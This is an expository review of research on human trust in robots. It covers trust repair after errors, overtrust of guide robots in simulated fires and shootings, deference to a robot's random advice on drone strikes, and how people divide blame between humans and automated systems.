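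De Visser, Monfort and colleagues argued earlier, in *Almost Human* (2016), that human likeness makes trust more resilient. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, especially under greater uncertainty. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers responded to their errors in human-like ways.

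The two studies conflict less than they seem to. De Visser and colleagues varied the type of adviser, while Topoglu and colleagues used the same robot throughout and varied whether it moved. People can easily excuse a likeable adviser whose advice gradually gets worse, but they notice an interruption at once and may find it more offensive from a robot that has been nodding along.

"Resilient" trust is also not necessarily good. The advice in those experiments was getting worse, so people should have trusted it less. If a friendly face makes a worker slower to notice that a robot arm's grip is failing, it makes her less safe. Likewise, participants who stopped following Pepper's illogical advice were responding well.

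A robot's appearance may also change which message works best. In Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?*, half the participants worked with a robot resembling Pepper and half with an industrial arm. Explanations led to the highest integrity ratings for the humanoid, while promises did so for the arm. The message's effect on integrity ratings differed significantly between the robots overall, but no individual comparison was significant, so it is too early to design a robot's apologies around its shape.

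People's experience with one robot may also affect how they respond to the next. In a study described in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), people worked with robots over four consecutive days. Those who started with an error-prone robot reported more rapport when they switched to a reliable one, perhaps partly because it was better than the first. A worker might similarly warm to a mediocre robot arm if it replaced a worse one.

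### When repair makes trust less accurate

Trust repair improves calibration when it moves a person's trust closer to the robot's actual reliability. For example, the firefighting robot had not malfunctioned and its explanation was true, so the players who trusted it again were right to. But they could not check the explanation, and a false one would probably have worked just as well.

A robot's message is informative only if the robot is more likely to give it when it is true. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody has fixed her robot arm's gripper, and the arm then announces a repair. If it announces one 95% of the time after a real repair and 10% of the time otherwise, she should be about 90% sure that the gripper has been fixed. If it plays the same recording after every drop, whether or not there was a repair, she should still be 50% sure.

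Most experiments use largely scripted robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers often decide in advance both when a robot will fail and what it will say next. In one experiment, a warehouse robot promised to get the right box next time but was set to fail again three boxes later. In another, some hospital robots said the problem would not happen again, while the researchers kept the failure rate at one in four.

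In the hospital experiment, regaining trust lowered participants' scores, because steering by hand earned more points on average than sending a robot alone. According to the researchers' model, people with high trust sent the robot alone on nearly every delivery, while people with low trust did so about half the time. A message that restored high trust therefore led participants to make the worse choice more often. If the robot's success rate had really risen above 87% after a repair, the message would have helped them.

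The sensor explanation in the military mission is a less obvious case because it was honest. Students learned from it that the robot could not reliably detect explosives. They were right to conclude that the robot meant them no harm, but this was no reason to rate its ability higher. Nobody had improved the sensor, so following the robot down the next path would have been as dangerous as before. Kox and colleagues point out that losing trust after a malfunction can be useful, though they also want to keep people from trusting robots too little.

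Some of the trust an apology restores may not last. In the construction experiment, participants also rated their trust after reflecting briefly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that those aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. With only 30 participants, the age difference is uncertain. Overall, the robot's expressions made people feel better about working with it but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable.

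A robot's apology is better justified when the robot has also improved, because the apology then draws attention to real evidence. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* describes research in which a robot apologised for its mistake and learned from it. People were more willing to trust the robot again when they could see it had improved.

Designers can also give people accurate information before anything goes wrong. Kox and colleagues recommend that a partner disclose its priorities before a mission rather than after an explosion. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a partner stated its level of certainty, for example by reporting that it detected danger "with 80% certainty". People trusted this partner more, and their trust fell less when its advice was wrong. Stating certainty works only if the figure is accurate. A robot arm that claimed 99% certainty about every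 part would lead a worker to trust it too much with oily ones.

If a robot keeps failing, it may be better to reduce how much people rely on it than to restore their trust. The construction study proposes that after repeated errors a robot should automatically ask a person to confirm its actions or switch to a safer mode. The worker could then keep using the arm without deciding whether to believe its apology.

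Even an honest promise can take a long time to check. If a technician says the repaired arm now drops fewer than one part in 1,000, the arm would have to handle twenty parts an hour for nearly four working weeks without a drop before the worker could confirm it. Until then, she has better reason to rely on the technician's test results than on anything the arm says.

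## Simulated emergencies: following a robot that has already failed

Most laboratory experiments give people time to reassess a robot after it makes an error, and little happens to them if they misjudge it. In a simulated fire or shooting, people have to decide quickly whether to follow a robot, and many follow one they saw get lost a few minutes earlier.

### A mock fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported what was probably the first experiment on trust in a robot during an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each participant to a conference room. For some participants, the researcher first steered it into the wrong room and drove it in a circle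 twice.

Participants then read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had entered by, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost. The researchers had expected that half to refuse. In their earlier tests, which used simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

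The experiment shows that most people will still follow a robot after seeing it make an error. It doesn't show that the error has no effect, because only 13 people saw the robot get lost. If a fifth of all people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 refused. Following the robot to a back exit was also a sensible choice, even though it had been a poor guide, because the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance.

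The researchers also tested variants on a few more people (presumably about 16, since the institute counts 42 volunteers in all). In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people still followed it during the fire. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Some participants followed its directions towards the room. Most did not leave the way they had come, though that group could include people who simply waited beside the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded anyone not to follow.

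### Virtual fires and shootings

It is hard to stage a fake emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. Alan Wagner, who had worked on the mock fire, therefore moved to virtual reality with a new team. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes the move.

A team led by the University of California, Merced published the largest result from this work in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. Hong (2026) gives the main figures in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the South Korean news site Insight. The team put about 300 students into a virtual copy of the laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, participants smelled smoke from a device around the neck and felt warmth from a heater. In the shooting scenario, they heard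 recorded screams and breaking glass.

The guide robot went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes, then announced an emergency and told participants to follow it. Of those it tried to lead, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also reports the figure as nearly three in five.

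People followed a humanoid robot more often (69%) than a less humanlike one (49%). The overall rate is midway between the two, so the groups were probably about the same size. If each had about 100 people, the true difference could plausibly be from 7 to 33 percentage points.

When the robot switched off instead of leading, every participant escaped or hid. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) had set out this comparison in an earlier design for the shooting scenario, in which a separate group heard the robot announce an emergency and say it would power down. The result is strong evidence that the robot's guidance drew people towards danger, because participants without it took the threat seriously and had no trouble finding safety.

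In the 2023 design, every participant was meant to see the robot make two wrong turns, so there was no error-free robot for comparison. If the final study kept that design, it can't show how much the errors reduced following. Perhaps 80% would have followed a robot that had never got lost. Robinette and colleagues did include an error-free robot, but every participant followed the robot whether or not it had made errors, so their experiment couldn't measure the effect either.

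A robot can also put people in danger by telling them to stay put. UC Merced's *How I AI* mentions another study from the laboratory in which more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

### Random advice about drone strikes

In a fire, people may follow a robot because they have no time to think. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people also defer to a robot when they can take as long as they like to decide.

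Participants controlled an imaginary armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot gave its opinion. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

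In the first of two experiments, 135 participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that final choices were right about half the time, but that figure applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants rarely changed their answers in the other rounds, so their overall accuracy must have been about 63%.

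If participants began equally accurate in both kinds of round, they must have abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. So they resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Changing an answer could be reasonable. If a person and a robot make independent errors, someone who is 60% sure of her answer should switch whenever she thinks the robot is right more than 60% of the time. Participants' confidence averaged 49 out of 100 in the answers they reversed and 66 in those they kept despite the robot's disagreement. They never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. They were no more confident after switching, so they seem to have given in without being convinced.

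A robot standing in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, the most humanlike of several virtual robots had slightly more influence than the least humanlike.

### Why people follow

The UC Merced researchers think extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to rely on others, which becomes dangerous if they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. The contrast between the mock fire and the earlier tests without danger fits this account, but those tests also took place on a screen, so danger was not the only difference.

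Stress is probably not the whole explanation. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) cites research showing that most people in emergencies move calmly to an exit and comply closely with directions. Following a guide may therefore be normal behaviour rather than a lapse of judgement. In the UC Merced study, people whose robot switched off faced the same emergencies and all reached safety. If stress narrowed people's attention, it must have narrowed it onto the robot, because people left on their own still found exits. The drone experiment shows that people can rely too heavily on a robot even without time pressure.

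People may instead assume that the robot knows something they don't. Wagner, who also worked on the drone experiment, said after the mock fire that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do". *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) raises the same possibility. The assumption has some basis in a burning building, since a guide robot could well be connected to the smoke alarms.

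The drone experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people were responding at least partly to its apparent competence, rather than just deferring to authority. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have called the robot intelligent because they had already taken its advice.

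Participants may also have been obeying the experimenter. Robinette and colleagues suggested that people might have followed the robot out of politeness, because they sensed no real danger, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. They also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure.

The 2023 design for the shooting scenario was meant to prevent this. The robot reminded participants they could go anywhere, then followed them for two minutes while they explored. It later had them choose an exit and lead the way out, and told them they could use any visible exit at any time. It also claimed that its software was separate from the program that decided what would happen. After all this, few participants can have thought they had no choice. But the same robot had explained the task, taught them to walk in virtual reality and led the tours. To them,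 it was partly the experimenter, and they had already spent several minutes doing what it asked.

Authority can also make people feel less responsible for the outcome. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may shift responsibility to a robot in risky situations, and Holbrook's laboratory is studying whether they do so when they feel the robot is "in charge". But a robot's authority has limits. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that when a robot and a crowd headed for different exits in a simulated emergency, most people followed the crowd.

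Another explanation is that people think an error on a tour has little to do with an emergency, which would explain why only errors during the mock fire deterred them from following the robot. But a guide needs to find its way in both situations, so participants would have to assume that the robot navigated differently in emergencies, for example by using stored exit routes. Errors during the fire were also easier to recognise, because a dark room full of furniture looks like a bad way out whatever people think of the robot. In the UC Merced study, the robot's admissions of error may have restored some trust, since in the tangram experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, acknowledging an error raised trust.

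The difference between the two UC Merced robots suggests that social feelings matter too, as does the finding that people who liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with these findings. It reports that errors by the humanoid robot Pepper made people more suspicious, especially if it was expressive. But Pepper's errors were in the conversation itself, and its listeners, who were in no danger, could be suspicious without risk.

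Several of these explanations could be true at once. Researchers could separate them by changing one feature of the emergency at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stress narrows attention | Run the same evacuation as a calm drill and track where people look | In the emergency, people look at exit signs less and follow the robot more |
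| The robot seems to know more | Tell some participants that it has no map and cannot detect smoke or gunfire | They follow it less often |
| People defer to the experimenter | Have a robot with no role in running the study appear only when the emergency starts | Fewer people follow it |
| The earlier error seems irrelevant | Have the robot get lost during a fire drill rather than on a tour | The error reduces following more |

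The last test also needs a group whose robot never gets lost. Holbrook and colleagues planned to use eye tracking to study whether tunnel vision keeps frightened people from noticing exit signs.

### Following without forgiving

Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it, though strictly this percentage measures reliance.

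Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar building thinks a guide robot has a 95% chance of leading her to safety. After it gets lost twice, she lowers her estimate to 60%. When the alarm sounds, she gives herself only a 50% chance of finding the way out alone, so she follows the robot. Her trust has fallen by more than a third and hasn't recovered, but an experimenter who recorded only her route would see no effect of the errors.

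This reasoning fits the mock fire better than the UC Merced study, where safe exits or hiding places were close by. Even there, people might have followed the robot without forgiving it. Some may have followed out of habit, without thinking about its wrong turns. Others may have gone along despite their doubts, as participants seem to have done in the drone experiment and in Salem and colleagues' study of a faulty home robot.

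In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge that their experiments partly conflict with their risk-based theory of trust.

The 2023 study included some of the measurements needed to identify forgiveness. Participants rated how likable and intelligent the robot seemed in the first building, after its wrong turns in the second, and again after the crisis. If the ratings fell after the wrong turns and stayed low among people who followed the robot, those people relied on it without forgiving it. Even if the ratings fully recovered after the crisis, that might not show forgiveness, because people who have just escaped may rate the robot higher out of relief.

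### Virtual danger and trained crews

Behaviour in virtual reality resembles behaviour in staged evacuations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical experiment in a matching virtual building. In both, a fire alarm sounded while participants read an article, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of nearer, familiar ones. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in the two settings.

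But the physical evacuation was also staged. The comparison shows that a virtual fire can substitute for a staged one, but it doesn't show that either resembles a real fire. People who know they can't burn have less reason to leave a robot that is heading for the flames, which would make the experiments overstate how readily people follow robots. Real fear could also make people cling to a guide, and the experiments would then understate how readily they follow. Holbrook and colleagues were adding suits that stimulate the nerves and muscles so that a simulated injury would hurt.

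Most participants in the evacuation experiments were students, and a trained crew might behave differently. *Modeling affective and autonomic user states in immersive de-escalation training* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In that study, eleven serving police officers in Canada met a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis. Their heart rates rose, but officers with better de-escalation skills seemed to show healthier patterns of stress. The study was small and involved no robot. At most, it suggests that skilled people respond to stress differently. That would help in an evacuation only if stress is what makes people follow a faulty robot.

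Training may do less to correct a worker's belief that the robot knows more than she does. A worker who has practised leaving a factory by the nearest door hardly needs a robot to guide her out in a fire. But if a robot reports a gas leak that she can't see or smell, her drills may have taught her to act on the warning at once. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty were also professionals, and their ship still ran aground.

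If a plant relied on people to refuse a robot's dangerous instructions, their refusal would be a safety function. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would allow it to fail at most one time in ten. In the UC Merced study, students failed to refuse 59% of the time. At that rate, if a guide robot gave a dangerous instruction in one emergency out of 100, someone near it would still head towards danger in about one emergency out of 170. Trained crews would have to fail no more than about a sixth as often as the students to reach even SIL 1.

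Some researchers would rather not give robots this authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability as reasons for robots to keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of leading it. Holbrook recommends making robots less humanlike in some settings. Both approaches could lead to more deaths if the robot's directions are good. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay in a building when the alarm sounds, and that those who leave sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and use the entrance they know.

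## Vignettes, money games and surveys: who is blamed and how much error is tolerated

Most people who judge a robot's error, such as jurors, regulators, managers and customers, hear about it afterwards. Their opinions can affect who pays and whether the robot stays in use. Psychologists study these judgements with vignettes, short written accounts of an accident. Participants read that a person, a machine or both caused harm, then rate how much each is to blame, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can replace the person in the story with a machine and leave the rest unchanged, which is rarely possible with real accidents.

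### When a person and a machine both err

Many vignettes are about self-driving cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, who was supposed to watch and step in if the main driver made an error. Either could be a human or a machine. In one version, only the backup erred, by steering into the pedestrian when the main driver was on a safe course. In the other, both erred, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing.

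When only one driver erred, participants gave that driver about 60 points more than the other, and it made little difference whether the driver was human. When both erred, they gave the human about 17 points more than the machine. This happened in each of the first two studies, with 786 and 382 people. (The scores combine ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death.)

The machine's blame score also depended on its partner. Machines averaged 68 points when they filled both roles. A machine that made the same error alongside a human scored 57 as the main driver and 53 as the backup. In the second study, a machine scored 76 when it drove alone, 60 when it was the main driver with a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup. People blamed the machine less as its share of the driving fell. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame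 and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) cites other studies of shared driving in which people divided blame according to how much control each party seemed to have.

The extra blame for humans shrank when Awad and colleagues made their test more realistic. It was 11 points among 375 people who read the story as a newspaper article, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, where both drivers scored between 65 and 70. They call the last result a replication. The 2.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is less than a sixth of the original.

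The size of the bias matters for their policy advice. They warn that juries would tend to excuse carmakers when both drivers err, leaving them too little reason to improve their cars, and suggest that national rules may be needed instead. A bias of 17 points might well change verdicts, but one of 2.6 points seems less likely to, even though 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the national sample leaned the same way.

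The results also bear on whether people will intervene when a machine goes wrong. In the first study's statistical model, a human backup receives about 85 points of blame for wrongly steering into the pedestrian and about 76 for failing to steer away. A worker supervising a robot might conclude that she will be blamed more for a bad override than for a missed one. Awad and colleagues worry that people may learn to protect themselves by leaving a machine's mistakes uncorrected.

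### When only one of them is driving

Liu and Du found what looks like the opposite bias, according to *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, a release from the Society for Risk Analysis. Participants read about a partly automated car that crashed because of either its automation or its human driver. They assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human who caused the same crash. When the automation was at fault, they also wanted more compensation for the victim and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

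The wording of the stories may explain some of this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Liu and Du attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a lasting fault that other cars of the same model may share, while inattention is a brief lapse that most drivers will recognise in themselves. If participants were reacting to this difference, they might have been just as harsh towards a human driver with an untreated medical condition.

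Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping the events identical. They showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and a major one. Half read that the driver was an experienced human, and half that it was a computer with "an impeccable safety record". In five of the six incidents, people blamed the computer more than the human and trusted it less.

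In the sixth, a car passing a stopped bus hit pedestrians who were crossing in front of it, and people blamed the human more. A second experiment linked this reversal to foresight. People expect a human driver, but not a computer, to realise that someone may step out from in front of a bus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people blame each driver for failing at what they think it should be good at, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard. By this reasoning, a worker would blame a robot arm more for misjudging a distance than for failing to guess that her colleague was about to reach across the bench.

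The largest of these experiments found only a small difference, which disappeared when people learned more. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection, in which either a human taxi driver or a self-driving taxi had hit another car and injured its driver. After reading a deliberately vague account, participants gave the self-driving taxi 64.0 points of blame and the human 59.8. With one person picked at random from each group, the one judging the self-driving taxi would give more blame only about 55% of the time.

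Participants then received five pieces of evidence, such as whether the driver had foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose from 61.9 to 72.9, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. Trying to prevent the crash clearly affected blame, and in all 14 versions that attracted the most blame, the driver had made no effort to avoid it. A robot arm that visibly brakes before it hits someone may therefore attract less blame than one that doesn't, even if the injury is the same.

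*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), a more recent paper, found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. Its three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. People assigned more blame to whichever had broken a norm. The more they blamed the human, the less they blamed the machine, and vice versa.

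| Study | Situation | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine share a car, and one errs | Whichever erred |
| Awad and colleagues | They share a car, and both err | The human, by 17 points at first and 2.6 in the national sample |
| Liu and Du | They share a car, and one causes the crash | The machine, compared with a human who caused the same crash |
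| Zhang and colleagues | One of them drives, and fault is unclear | The machine in five incidents, the human in one |
| Stojilović and colleagues | One of them drives, and fault is unclear | The machine by 4 points, then neither once details were known |
| Meier and colleagues | They act independently | Whichever broke a norm |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Awad and colleagues measured how people divide blame between two parties to the same accident. Zhang and colleagues and Stojilović and colleagues tested whether a machine gets more blame than a human would in the same position. A machine can get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less when they share the driving.

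Missing information probably explains much of the harshness towards machines. When people don't know why a car crashed, they have to guess, and someone who has just read about an "impeccable safety record" may guess that something is badly wrong with the car. The extra blame disappeared when Stojilović and colleagues supplied the missing details. Early reactions to a robot accident may therefore be a poor guide to what people will think once investigators publish their findings.

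The extra blame for humans when both parties err is harder to explain. A duty to supervise doesn't account for it, since people also put extra blame on human main drivers supervised by a machine. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see voluntary human acts as causes more readily than physical events, but leave the question open. Meier and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because their humans and machines worked independently. They could also easily have missed a difference of 2.6 points with 628 people spread over three studies.

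It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people who work with robots. Liu and Du conjecture that surgeons using medical robots and pilots of military drones might face the same asymmetry. Meier and colleagues used medical and military stories, which are closer to these settings, but readers' opinions of a surgeon in a story can't show how surgeons would divide the blame between themselves and a robot after an operation goes wrong.

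### Robots that have to choose

In some accidents nobody makes an error, because every option harms someone. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), gave people a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one other person. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. They judged a robot that looked humanlike more as they would judge a human.

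This could be a problem for designers of industrial robots, which usually respond to danger with a protective stop. Suppose a robot arm freezes because someone has stepped into its path, and the heavy part it is holding then slips onto a second person. The safety rules may have required the stop. If the dilemma results carry over, people will still blame the robot for its inaction more than they would blame a human colleague who froze. It is far from certain that they do, since participants knew that the robot in the dilemma could have saved four lives.

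People also care about more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which a rescuer had to choose between saving one innocent accident victim and saving two people who had caused the accident. Participants approved more of a robot that saved the innocent person. So people might criticize a rescue robot for following instructions to save as many people as possible.

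Many people would rather machines didn't make moral decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. The aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well, so a lower error rate would not fully overcome it.

### Operators, makers and employers

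The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming this person similarly protects the system and the company that built it. A factory could put a worker in this position by telling them to watch a robot arm all day and press the stop button if it moves too fast, even though the arm can cross the bench before anyone could react.

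The idea has roots in the history of aviation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a Data & Society paper by Elish and Hwang, traces the development of autopilots and cruise control and finds that people continued to focus on human responsibility even as automation took over more human tasks.

Some experimental evidence supports Elish. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a study by Beckers and colleagues in which participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. The researchers call this mismatch a "culpability gap", because research on human attention has long shown that people struggle to stay alert while a machine drives.

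Part of the explanation may be that the operator is usually the last person who could have prevented the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites several studies in which people held the cause closest to the outcome more responsible than earlier ones. It also cites an exception, which is that being last hardly matters if the last person followed the rules and an earlier one broke them. If so, a worker who followed her procedure should attract much less blame once people learn that her employer had skipped the robot's maintenance. Easy access to the maintenance records would therefore help her considerably.

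One objection to the crumple-zone account is that participants may simply be applying the law as they know it. Zhang and colleagues note that most European states require drivers of cars with driving assistance to monitor the system, and can charge them with negligence after a crash. Someone who blames such a driver may be recognising a duty the driver accepted rather than showing bias. Whether that duty is fair depends on whether a normal, attentive person could have carried it out. To know whether it could fairly hold its supervisors to account, a factory could check this in advance, as the FAA requires aircraft manufacturers to do for crews.

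Another objection is that people still blame makers and employers. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, the taxi company received 34.8 points of blame when a human was driving and 68.4 when the taxi drove itself. This difference is much larger than the one between the drivers themselves. A randomly chosen participant in the self-driving group would blame the company more than one in the human-driver group about 77% of the time. These participants readily assigned blame, whereas philosophers have worried about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody takes the blame. Participants also blamed the victim slightly more when the taxi drove itself (26.3 points, compared with 20.9 when a human was driving).

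The self-driving taxi had no human operator, so it can't show how having one would affect the company's blame. The best evidence on this comes from Awad and colleagues' first study, in which a human partner reduced the machine's blame by 11 to 15 points. The protection was only partial, since the machine still scored more than 50. Awad and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the national sample, so we don't know whether this reduction would have shrunk as much as the other difference did.

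A company that puts a person in charge of a robot may therefore be blamed less after an accident, whether or not the arrangement makes accidents less likely. A regulator has reason to be suspicious if the human supervisor has no visible role other than taking responsibility.

### Paying to punish a machine

It isn't clear what people mean when they blame a machine. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) cite growing evidence that the public will blame an AI system itself for harm. But Awad and colleagues note that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should be punished. Their participants may also have treated the car as a stand-in for its manufacturer, since they gave the two similar scores.

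Games with real money offer a stricter test because participants have to pay to punish. Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026) reports a series of such experiments. According to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026), more than 6,000 people took part. They paid to punish an unfair algorithm as often as they punished an unfair human, and became just as angry.

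The algorithm could not feel the loss, which may have affected how satisfying it was to punish. In one study, people felt less strongly that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Later studies only partly reproduced this pattern, so Eng and Yam conclude only that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine responded by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers.

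These results apply only partly to robot errors. An algorithm that makes an unfair offer leaves the participant worse off, apparently on purpose and for someone's benefit, whereas nobody benefits when a robot arm drops a part. An unfair offer is more like a robot taking a risk to save time, as the military partner in Kox and colleagues' experiment did when it chose the quickest route. People would probably pay to punish such a robot much more often than one whose sensor had failed, but these games did not test errors.

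The desire to punish a machine, even while knowing it has no feelings, does seem likely to carry over. This complicates the study of reliance. Suppose a robot arm swings close to a worker's head, and she refuses to use it for the rest of the week even though this makes her job harder. She may have lost trust in the arm, or she may still think it is reliable and be refusing in protest, perhaps hoping her manager will notice. A researcher might record lost trust in either case. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to ask how often she expects the arm to fail.

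The role of the machine's reply is more troubling, because if a contrite message makes people feel that justice has been done, a company could satisfy them without changing anything. A robot's scripted apology raises the same problem, but here the message may also reduce the pressure to compensate the victim.

People are sometimes less angry at machines than at humans. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI system denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving if they learned that the system had picked up its bias from historical data. The results may differ from those of the money games because the players were the victims, while people in the loan study were onlookers. People may also find discrimination by a human worse because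 it suggests prejudice. The explanation about historical data places the cause of the bias outside the machine, much as the weak sensor did for the military robot, but it doesn't make later loan decisions fairer.

### How safe is safe enough?

In blame studies, participants answer questions about a single accident. To find out how many accidents people would accept, researchers have asked how safe a self-driving car would need to be.

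Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* Some participants judged whether various levels of risk from human-driven cars were acceptable, and others judged the same levels for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted. By this measure, a self-driving car has to be four to five times as safe as a human-driven one to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the present risk on the roads.

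These demands are less strict than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, and average 30 miles an hour, they cause one death in about 3.3 million hours of driving. A car five times as safe would cause one in 17 million hours. A car a hundred times as safe would cause one in 330 million, which is still about three times the rate aviation allows for that single condition. So people who seem to be asking for perfection from a self-driving car may be asking for less than they already get from an airliner's systems.

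In three experiments with 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. The researchers traced this reluctance to algorithm aversion and to people's belief that they drive better than average, both of which proved hard to change.

The second reason is less irrational than it sounds. If a few dangerous drivers cause a large share of deaths, most drivers are safer than average. For example, if a tenth of drivers cause half of all deaths, the rest have only 56% of the average risk, and a self-driving car would have to be 1.8 times as safe as the average driver to match them. It would still take overconfidence to explain why people demand a car four or five times as safe, let alone a hundred times. The reason doesn't apply to pedestrians, who benefit from any car that is safer than the average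 one on the road.

An experienced worker could reason similarly about a robot arm. If she has placed parts for ten years without hurting anyone, she may not be impressed that the arm has fewer accidents than the average employee. Her employer, who has to consider the whole workforce, may still be right to install it.

People describe tolerance differently in open-ended discussion than in numerical surveys. *Designing 'Apologetic' Systems Could Boost Trust in Technology* (Tognetti, 2025) describes focus groups by Galit Nimrod and colleagues on whether people forgive machines. Participants described a process that involved recognising human responsibility, accepting that technology has flaws, and weighing a machine's benefits against its errors. Nimrod compares devices to companions and says that "we get disappointed, angry, but also forgive".

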